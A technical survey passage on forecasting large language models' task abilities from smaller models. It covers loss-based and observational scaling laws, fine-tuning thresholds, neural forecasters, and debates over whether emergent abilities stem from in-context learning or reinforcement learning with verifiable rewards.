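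Translation needs a real forecast, in which researchers fit a law to the smaller models of a new family and publish its predictions before training the larger ones. They would have to specify in advance the tasks, the scoring rule, the snapshot (the last one is the natural choice) and how large an error would count as failure. The law should also have to predict better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the next model will score the same as the largest one so far. On word content with ten irrelevant words, that baseline would have predicted the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy to within 1.4 points. On copying across a gap, it would have been wrong by 23 points at 6.9 billion parameters, and any smooth curve through the smaller models would probably have been wrong by more.

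## How well small models forecast large ones

Several methods for forecasting a larger model's task scores from smaller models work fairly well once some of the smaller models can partly do the task. There is much less evidence that forecasts work when all the smaller models score at chance. The best evidence covers four benchmarks and forecasts for models with two to four times the compute.

### Two curves with the same flat start

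Suppose that accuracy on a test with four options per question follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steeply it rises. The table compares two such curves.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy, k = 3 and m = 24 | Accuracy, k = 2 and m = 26 |
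|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 10^23 | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| 10^24 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| 10^25 | 96.4% | 33.9% |

A developer whose largest model used 10^22 FLOPs can't tell which curve her models are on, because the curves differ by only 0.16 percentage points there. She would need about 290,000 questions to bring the standard error of one model's score down to half that difference, and MMLU has 14,042. With a thousand times the compute, a model on one curve would be nearly perfect and a model on the other would be poor.

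With one model at 10^23 FLOPs, about 700 questions would separate the curves by the same standard. A forecaster therefore learns far more from the first model to score above chance than from all the models before it. Forecasting is much easier when the fit includes such a model, and published success rates often combine forecasts that had one with forecasts that didn't.

### From compute to loss to score

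The most common method has two steps. The developer first fits a scaling law to her small models and uses it to predict the planned model's loss. She then plots the small models' task scores against their losses, fits a second curve, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. The second curve is often logistic, like the two above but with loss in place of compute. Some researchers measure loss on general text, and others measure it on the task's correct answers.

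Small errors in predicted loss can become large errors in predicted accuracy. Suppose accuracy in percent is 25 + 70/(1 + e^(10(L − 2))), where L is the loss in nats, and the planned model will reach a loss of 2.00 and score 60 percent. A predicted loss that is 0.05 nats too high gives a forecast of 51 percent, and one that is 0.05 too low gives 69 percent. These errors occur even if the curve from loss to accuracy is exactly right, which it won't be if the small models are all on its flat part.

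Two early forecasts are still widely cited. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI predicted task performance directly from compute. According to Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, that forecast extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but it covered abilities that had already emerged in smaller models. It therefore doesn't show whether abilities can be predicted from the flat part of the curve, before they emerge. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used a task-specific loss to predict performance, as in the two-step method. Both models are now several generations old.

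Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report more results for the two-step method in *Signal and Noise*. They fitted it to models with up to about 1 billion parameters and used it to predict the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on 30 tests. They predicted both each test's usual score, such as accuracy or exact match, and bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows some of the errors as percentages of the true value.

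| Test | Error, usual score | Error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| Average score on all 30 tests | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Forecasts for most of the knowledge tests were within 10 percent of the true value. Forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests were much less accurate. If a model solves 60 percent of GSM8K, an error of 38.6 percent means a forecast of about 37 or 83 percent. Small models can hardly do these tests at all, so the curve is fitted mostly to the flat start, where scores barely change with scale. The average score across all the tests was easy to predict, as average loss is, but a forecaster can't use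 it to predict a single ability.

Bits per byte lowered the error on 73 percent of the tests, partly by changing the quantity being forecast. A developer who knows how much probability the next model will give to a correct solution still doesn't know how many problems it will solve, for the same reasons that any smooth score is hard to convert to a strict one. The gain is more useful to someone choosing between training methods than to someone who wants to know whether a model will be able to do something.

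Some of the forecast error comes from noise in the large model's own score, which moves up and down between the last snapshots of its training run and limits how accurate any forecast can be. Heineman and colleagues measured this noise as the standard deviation of the 13-billion-parameter model's score over its final 30 snapshots, relative to its mean score. Across tests, the noise had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast error, so it accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in error between tests. Averaging the small models' last few snapshots before fitting reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tests when the researchers scored them by bits per byte.

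They also tested an easier forecast, using small models to predict which of two larger models will do better. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked whether the ranking at 150 million parameters held at 1 billion. On the average score over all the tests, it held for 77 percent of pairs. On GSM8K it held for only 46 percent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Ranking the models by bits per byte on GSM8K raised this to 77 percent. A test was more reliable if the models' scores were widely spread compared with the noise, and more questions didn't always help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratio of spread to noise ranked models more accurately than all 57 together. Earlier reviewers had found many wrong answer keys in 20 MMLU subjects, and half of those were among the 20 subjects with the worst ratio.

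### The 39 percent result

The second step assumes that a task's score follows a simple curve in the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this is true. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 paper by Gadre and colleagues, who had tested models of many sizes with few-shot prompts and whose title announces that language models "scale reliably". They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to

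score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

or a similar curve, meaning one that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks did, or 39 percent. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction
- noisy, where there was a trend but the points scattered widely around it
- trendless
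- breakthrough, where scores stayed flat and then rose in an S-shape.

The 39 percent figure is good evidence that a developer can't assume a simple curve for a new task, but it's only a rough measure of how many tasks are predictable. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might group some tasks differently. The 46 tasks also aren't a random sample. The figure may overstate predictability because it describes fits to finished models, and as with the loss law, a curve that fits well can still extrapolate badly. It may also understate predictability, because a breakthrough task is predictable once a few models are past the bend, and a noisy task might look regular with more questions or averaged snapshots.

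How the developer measures the loss also matters. Comparing models trained on different text requires a common validation text, and the choice of that text can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another collection of web text, when researchers measured loss on C4. The order flipped for the same models and CoQA scores when they measured loss on computer code instead.

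Seemingly minor details of the test matter too. A second research group had tested its own models on ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues compared the two sets of results on a common loss scale. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The groups had used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one set because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

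### Borrowing models from other families

A developer with only four or five models in a family has few points for fitting an S-shaped curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed adding other developers' models. But model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. If one family needs four times as much compute as another to perform equally well, their scores won't lie on a single curve when plotted against compute.

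"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicts performance from a measure of general ability instead of compute. It uses the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three combinations of these scores captured about 97 percent of the variation between models, and one, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80 percent. Within each family, this main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The paper then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its values on the three combinations.

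They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and used it to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, all of which Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute. With up to 47 models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, which supports the suspicion that some of the original jumps looked sharper than they were because few model sizes had been tested.

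These fits included models above chance, though Ruan and colleagues describe the fitted models as only slightly better than random in many cases. In arithmetic, so many of the weaker models were close to perfect that the forecast was trivial, and the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value. Judging by the two curves above, a model slightly above chance is what a forecaster needs, so the results don't show that the method works when every fitted model is at chance.

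In May 2024 they published their fitted curves, and in September they checked them against 20 models released since then, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves predicted the new models' scores well. Few researchers in this field have tested a forecast this way. But the method calculates a new model's ability values from its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained and tested. The check therefore confirmed that a model's scores on some tests predict its scores on others. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must also extrapolate the straight line from compute to ability in its own model family, which adds further error.

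The same caution applies to their result on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from the scores of weaker models, and found that programming ability contributed heavily to the predictions. They held out the top tenth of models on each benchmark, which meant only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other, so the correct forecasts are encouraging but could be luck.

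Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47 in forecasts of how much writing out its reasoning helps a model on GSM8K. A small laboratory could therefore use this method for a new test in a few days.

### Bringing the threshold nearer

Snell and colleagues worked on the hard version of the problem, predicting an ability when every available model is still at chance. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model given examples only in its prompt. More fine-tuning data raises that threshold loss further. They measured the threshold for several amounts of data and extrapolated to almost none, which they took to represent few-shot prompting.

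They described each curve with two straight lines, flat until the loss falls to a value E and rising after that:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as

E = k × (log D)^α + C

and fitted all the constants together. To see how this works, take k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, with natural logarithms.

| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
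|---|---|
| 10,000, by fine-tuning | 2.21 |
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.10 |
| 100, by fine-tuning | 1.98 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.83 |

If the developer's best model has a loss of 1.95, she can observe the first three thresholds but not the last, because all her models still perform at chance with five examples in the prompt. The formula predicts that the last threshold is at a loss of 1.83.

The last row treats five examples in a prompt as five fine-tuning examples, although a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. Snell and colleagues found that setting the number of fine-tuning examples anywhere from one to several times the number of examples in the prompt gave similar forecasts, so the method doesn't depend much on this equivalence.

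They tested the method on snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They fitted it to the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against those with 7 and 13 billion, on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which was their criterion for success. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the forecast still worked:

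| Benchmark | Compute at the threshold, as a multiple of the largest fitted model's |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

On GSM8K, three of the fitted snapshots were just past the threshold. They scored under 3 percent, and always giving the most common answer scores 2.6 percent, so nobody would have noticed they had passed it without seeing the larger models' results. The forecast also worked without those three, which is the clearest evidence so far that researchers can forecast an ability from models that don't have it. MMLU and CommonsenseQA still had thresholds when the researchers scored models by the probability of the right answer, so strict scoring doesn't explain these thresholds. Du and colleagues found the same for MMLU.

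How impressive the forecasts are depends on how much compute it takes to lower the loss by 0.1 nats. Under the loss law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, tripling both parameters and tokens, from 10 billion and 200 billion, lowers the loss from 2.13 to 2.03 and takes nine times the compute. Four times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07. A forecaster who simply guessed that the ability was about to appear, at the loss her best model had already reached, might therefore also come within 0.1 nats. OpenLLaMA has different text and a different tokenizer, so its figures could be more favourable to the method, and many of the actual errors were well below 0.1 nats. Some forecasts from earlier snapshots also missed by a wide margin, so fitting a curve doesn't guarantee an error within that limit. Still, the simple guess is the right baseline for the method.

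A bigger concern is that the researchers picked four benchmarks on which they knew larger OpenLLaMA models rise above chance. They needed such benchmarks to check their forecasts, but this meant the test couldn't reveal false alarms, in which the method forecasts an ability that doesn't arrive. Four successes are also few, since a method that works half the time would succeed on all four about 6 percent of the time.

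The researchers made one forecast near what was then the frontier. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 percent. The researchers used the fine-tuned versions to estimate that a Llama 2 model would start to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta didn't release a Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

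Fine-tuning also needs examples with correct answers, often at least several hundred. These are easy to get for exam questions, but the researchers expect fine-tuning to be less effective for an ability that combines many skills over a long task. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use when prompted. If the second explanation is right, a model can be closer to an ability than its few-shot score suggests, which a developer would want to know even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

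### A network that forecasts training runs

All these methods assume a particular kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to make the forecast. The network receives a model's accuracy on a task at several points in training, the amounts of compute between those points, and the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. It returns a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point. The inputs include token probabilities because the average loss doesn't show which tokens the model has started to predict well.

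The researchers trained the network on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20 percent of each new run, the network predicted the remaining 80 percent with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves fitted to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also did better than the logistic curves on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer. Its error was no larger than usual on 13 tasks left out of its training. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

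By the researchers' own comparison, about 90 percent of the improvement came from using the past accuracies and dropping the fixed formula, and the rest came from the token probabilities. So the network mainly relies on how learning curves tend to continue, which it learned from many examples.

This differs from forecasting a large model from small ones because the network needs data from the first fifth of the run it predicts. By then, the developer has already chosen the model's size and started paying for the run. The forecast can extend to at most five times the compute already used. The network was also trained on completed runs, including some in which models learned tasks that the model in the new run hasn't learned yet. This may help it detect early signs that a formula would miss, but it doesn't ensure that the network can predict an ability that no model has.

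A low average error can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a method is off by 1.5 points on 65 tasks and misses a jump of 30 points on the last one. Its average error is 1.93 points, slightly better than the published figure. MMLU scores vary so little at these sizes that predicting the average accuracy of the training runs for every new run gives an error of only 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. Hu and colleagues report that the network's 80 percent ranges contain the true accuracy 77.6 percent of the time, which is good calibration overall. It would be more relevant to know how often they do so for the tasks and runs in which accuracy moved away from chance after the first 20 percent of the run. They tested only classification tasks, so the network's record doesn't cover written answers such as solutions to word problems.

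### Loss laws from very small models

The two-step method can also fail at its first step. Some researchers had concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too small to give a reliable loss law. In the 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that even models of 4 to 34 million parameters follow such a law, but that researchers usually miss it because they don't tune small models well enough.

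Before training a model, a developer chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size. A loss law is supposed to describe the lowest loss achievable with a given model size and amount of data. Poor settings raise the measured loss above this minimum, and if they are worse at some model sizes than at others, the curve of loss against model size bends or disappears.

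Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, kept the best at each size, and checked the resulting law on models with 67 to 268 million parameters. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256 settings per size.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer who tries only four random settings therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. She will underestimate the small models more than the large ones, so her curve will have the wrong slope.

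Trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest sizes takes about a third as much compute as a single run at 1 billion parameters, assuming data grows in proportion to parameters. Under that assumption, compute grows with the square of model size, so the larger run uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million.

Even when models are well tuned, a scaling law fitted to them isn't safe to extend very far. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network within a suitable range. The researchers compared transformers that place these layers before each main operation (pre-norm) with transformers that place them after it (post-norm). Pre-norm performed better at the sizes tested. When the researchers fitted a separate E for each design, where E is the loss that remains however large the model is, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm,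 but when both designs shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. The data couldn't show which assumption was right, so the researchers based their recommendation on the measured range and on how much harder post-norm was to tune.

### Equal loss and equal ability

All of that concerns loss. To infer abilities from loss, Lourie and colleagues assume that if two models were trained on the same data and have the same loss, they have about the same abilities, whatever their size, settings or architecture. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. Snell and colleagues also assume it when they use snapshots of one training run in place of separate models.

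Under this assumption, each collection of training text defines one curve per task, with loss on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. Every model trained on that text lies on the curve. A better architecture doesn't change the curve, but it lets a developer reach any point on it with less compute. The developer can therefore choose between architectures by loss alone, without forecasting task scores. This holds even if, over part of the curve, the score stays flat, jumps around or drops as loss falls.

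That makes the assumption useful for improving models but much less useful for predicting them. It implies that a large model will have the abilities that go with its loss, but nobody knows what those abilities are if no model has reached that loss. Lourie and colleagues make this distinction, so their optimism about small-scale experiments is compatible with the 39 percent result. All models can share a curve on a task even if nobody can extrapolate it.

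Reasonable evidence supports the assumption. Du and colleagues' three model sizes fell on one curve for each benchmark, and so did Snell and colleagues' models, even after fine-tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, pre-norm and post-norm models also fell on one curve on several multiple-choice tests. But these last models were tiny, and two models that both score near chance will agree whether or not the assumption is true.

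The assumption that models with equal loss have equal abilities has exceptions. Some of the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues retrained had similar training loss but very different MMLU scores, though they differed only in random seed. If that happens in ordinary pretraining, equal loss implies only an equal chance of having an ability. The assumption also isn't meant to hold when the training data changes, as the results on C4 and RedPajama illustrate. This is a serious limit in practice, because developers usually change the training text when they build a larger model, and their old curves then no longer apply.

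### Forecasts that could fail

A convincing test would start with a large set of tasks on which every small model in a family scores at chance, chosen without knowing which ones the larger models can do. For each task, forecasters would publish the probability that a larger model with a given amount of compute will score at least ten points above chance, and their best estimate of its score. Someone else would then test the larger model. Because the set would include tasks on which even the larger models stay at chance, false alarms would count against a method as much as missed jumps.

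Thirty tasks would be enough for a first answer if their results were fairly independent. A method with a 50 percent chance of being right on each task would have only about a 2 percent chance of getting 21 or more right. The forecasts should also have to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts the next model will still be at chance and another that always predicts it will start to improve. Unless they beat both, there is no evidence that the method gets useful information from the flat part of the curve.

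Forecasters could do much of this without training new models, because public families such as Pythia and OLMo include snapshots saved during training. They could make predictions from the early snapshots without looking at the later ones. But they may already know the later results, so a new family would be better. Its developer would have to use the same data and test format at every model size, and ideally train models with more than one random seed at the sizes where abilities appear.

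The most useful result would show how quickly forecasts become less accurate as the gap in compute grows from 3 to 10 to 100 times. For a model of fixed size, a training run has used four times as much compute by its end as it had a quarter of the way through. A method that works over a fourfold gap could therefore warn a developer in time to stop the run. To warn her before she decides to build the model, the method would probably have to work over a much larger gap.

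## Whether other new abilities depend on in-context learning

Forecasters have so far had to treat each test separately. If most new abilities were in-context learning applied to different material, a developer might need to forecast only that one ability. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2023, formally published in 2024) makes the best-known case for this. It argues that the abilities Wei and colleagues had called emergent come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

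### Taking the examples away

Most of the evidence for emergent abilities came from few-shot prompts or from models that developers had trained to follow instructions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study in which Lu and colleagues looked for these abilities without either. They tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests remembered facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests the forms of language rather than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the abilities tested by the other 20 tasks need in-context learning.

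However, a model that can do a task may still score low without examples because it doesn't know what the tester is asking for or how to format the answer. Madaan and colleagues' models had learned some of the material in MMLU but still scored at chance when they had to answer with a letter. GPT-3's arithmetic is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The largest model got about a third of the three-digit additions right without any examples, and memory or grammar is unlikely to explain this.

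### Instruction tuning as a trigger

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as requests, each paired with a good answer. Tuned models can do many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict Lu and colleagues. They reply that tuning teaches a model to get from the instruction what it would otherwise get from examples, so the instruction triggers the same ability. They call this implicit in-context learning.

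If they are right, a tuned model should succeed on roughly the tasks that its base model (the pretrained model before tuning) can do with examples. Some of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and compared the tuned models, without examples, with base models that had correct examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, three of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, the tuned models could solve only what the base models could solve with examples.

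They also trained some models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's scores again correlated with those of the tuned models. Making the prompts harder, in one case by translating them into Scottish Gaelic, lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

This fits the theory, but correlated scores are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so two quite different mechanisms would also produce correlated scores, and both would probably perform worse in Gaelic. The BIG-Bench result is more informative because it concerns which tasks a model can do at all, but it involves only six tasks, and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

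### Old models and an unanswered question

Berti and colleagues objected in early 2025 that the models Lu and colleagues tested were out of date. They pointed to much stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 96.4 percent of GSM8K's word problems. The objection is a good reason to run new tests before applying Lu and colleagues' findings to current systems. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high score doesn't refute those findings, because the model had a great deal of training after pretraining, and their main result concerns models without such training.

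A more serious problem for forecasters is that the theory explains how an ability is triggered but doesn't predict how strong it will be. All eight GPT-3 models had the same number of worked sums in their prompts, but only the largest was good at three-digit addition. Attributing all their scores to in-context learning doesn't help forecasters predict the largest model's score from the others.

Niu and colleagues' results suggest that in-context learning doesn't have a single strength that rises predictably and determines how well models do everything else. In the same Pythia models, copying improved suddenly, translation improved gradually, and accuracy on swapped capitals fluctuated. The theory therefore only replaces the question of when models will be able to do a task with the question of when they will be able to learn it from examples, which is about as hard to answer.

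### Learning from checked answers

Developers now commonly add a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes the dependence on examples harder to trace. The model attempts a problem several times, usually writing out long reasoning before each answer. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The prompt needs no worked examples, because the model has learned from its own attempts how to approach such problems.

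*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes the base model's existing ones more reliable.

They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of 92 percent.

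Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 70 percent chance of solving each of 60 percent of the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2 to 42 percent, which makes it far more useful, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99 to 60 percent because it can solve fewer of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's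 correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and for 24 of them the reasoning was sound in at least one attempt.

They deliberately gave the base models no examples. The models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text, but they solved difficult problems when given enough attempts. This counts against the strong form of Lu and colleagues' claim, since competition mathematics requires more than recall and grammar. At least in these models, examples may help mostly by making a good answer more likely on the first attempt. Recent base models may also have been trained on many worked questions and answers, which would make examples in the prompt less necessary.

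### When training goes beyond the base model

Other researchers have found gains that persist over many attempts. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they controlled everything it had seen. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent, provided that the problems used for reinforcement learning were just beyond the pretraining range, at 11 to 14 operations. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

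They argue that this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so the base models had little left to gain over many attempts. That is plausible, but a model with 100 million parameters trained only on artificial arithmetic is very different from a commercial one.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that a model that already knew two ways of transforming a string learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters solved 36.9 percent of unfamiliar combinations after learning the basic skills and then having reinforcement learning, but 10.5 percent after supervised training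 on combined tasks.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies appear. They taught three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. One learned only to work forwards through the steps, one learned only to work backwards from the result, and one learned both methods. All three scored about 80 percent on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version with both methods scored at least 95 percent because it had learned which method suited which problem. The other two levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent.

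Part of this disagreement is about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues call the chaining of known operations a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains as an improvement to an old strategy. Forecasters have a problem either way, because three models with nearly the same score before reinforcement learning were as much as 45 points apart afterward.

### Successes too rare to measure

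Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how much can depend on a few lucky attempts. Small models learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit, and could do each almost perfectly. Qu then tested the models on sequences that mixed the two operations, before and after reinforcement learning. Some models had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences in supervised training. The table gives results in percent, with those after reinforcement learning averaged over three seeds.

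| Model | Mixed examples | pass@1, before | pass@1, after | pass@64, before | pass@64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |

With no mixed examples, Qwen and Gemma each failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before reinforcement learning. Qwen then learned nothing, while Gemma reached 47.6 percent. Looking for the reason, Qu found that even before reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

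If Gemma solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, it would fail 9,600 attempts in a row 64 percent of the time, so the test was too small to detect the ability reliably. This is the flat-start problem again, made harder because reinforcement learning can turn an undetectable difference between two models into a gap of nearly 50 points.

It also makes claims about "new" abilities hard to assess. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. A language model normally gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so no number of failures can prove that it could not have produced a solution. Researchers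 can only say whether the base model would have found one within a stated number of attempts.

### Why a loss law covers less of the result

The loss law describes only pretraining, so it has no term for which problems are used in reinforcement learning, how many attempts the model makes at each, or how long it is allowed to reason before answering. A developer could know the pretraining loss exactly and still not know most of what determines the final model's ability.

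Even the base model's contribution depends on how likely it is to give good answers, which the average loss doesn't show. Suppose two models have the same loss, but one solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a million. If training includes 2,000 such problems with 8 attempts at each, the first model will produce an average of 16 successes to learn from, and the second will most likely produce none. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls the probability a model assigns to good answers its coverage, and argues that coverage matters more than cross-entropy for what later training can achieve. Pretraining does tend to improve coverage, according to the same paper, so loss and later ability are still related.

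Small amounts of pretraining data can also have large effects. Zhang and colleagues presented familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over, even for the longest problems, when problems from the new setting made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1 percent or less. A difference that small would be hard to detect in an average loss.

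Success over many attempts is a more promising input for a forecast. Qu cites earlier work in which this measure predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better than accuracy after supervised training did. In that work, higher accuracy after supervised training sometimes went with a worse final model. But success over many attempts can only be measured once the base model exists.

### A test on matched checkpoints

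Most of these comparisons change several things at once, including the model family, the pretraining data and the tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a language model from scratch and saving snapshots along the way. They then trained copies of each snapshot with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone widened the range of the model's successful answers, but it narrowed that range when it followed fine-tuning.

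That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The pretraining text may have included material resembling fine-tuning data, but outsiders can't check because the developers haven't published that text.

To test Lu and colleagues' theory, researchers would need to extend this design. They would take snapshots from models of several sizes and test each snapshot on the same tasks with no examples, a few examples and many examples. They would then test copies of each snapshot after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning, with several seeds and a fixed, large number of attempts per problem. The tasks should include some that the base model fails at even with many examples.

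If other abilities depend on in-context learning, few-shot scores should predict which tasks each copy can do, and predict them better than the base model's scores without examples. The copies should still fail at tasks that the base model can't learn from any number of examples. If reinforcement learning regularly made those tasks solvable, even an accurate forecast of in-context learning would miss those abilities.

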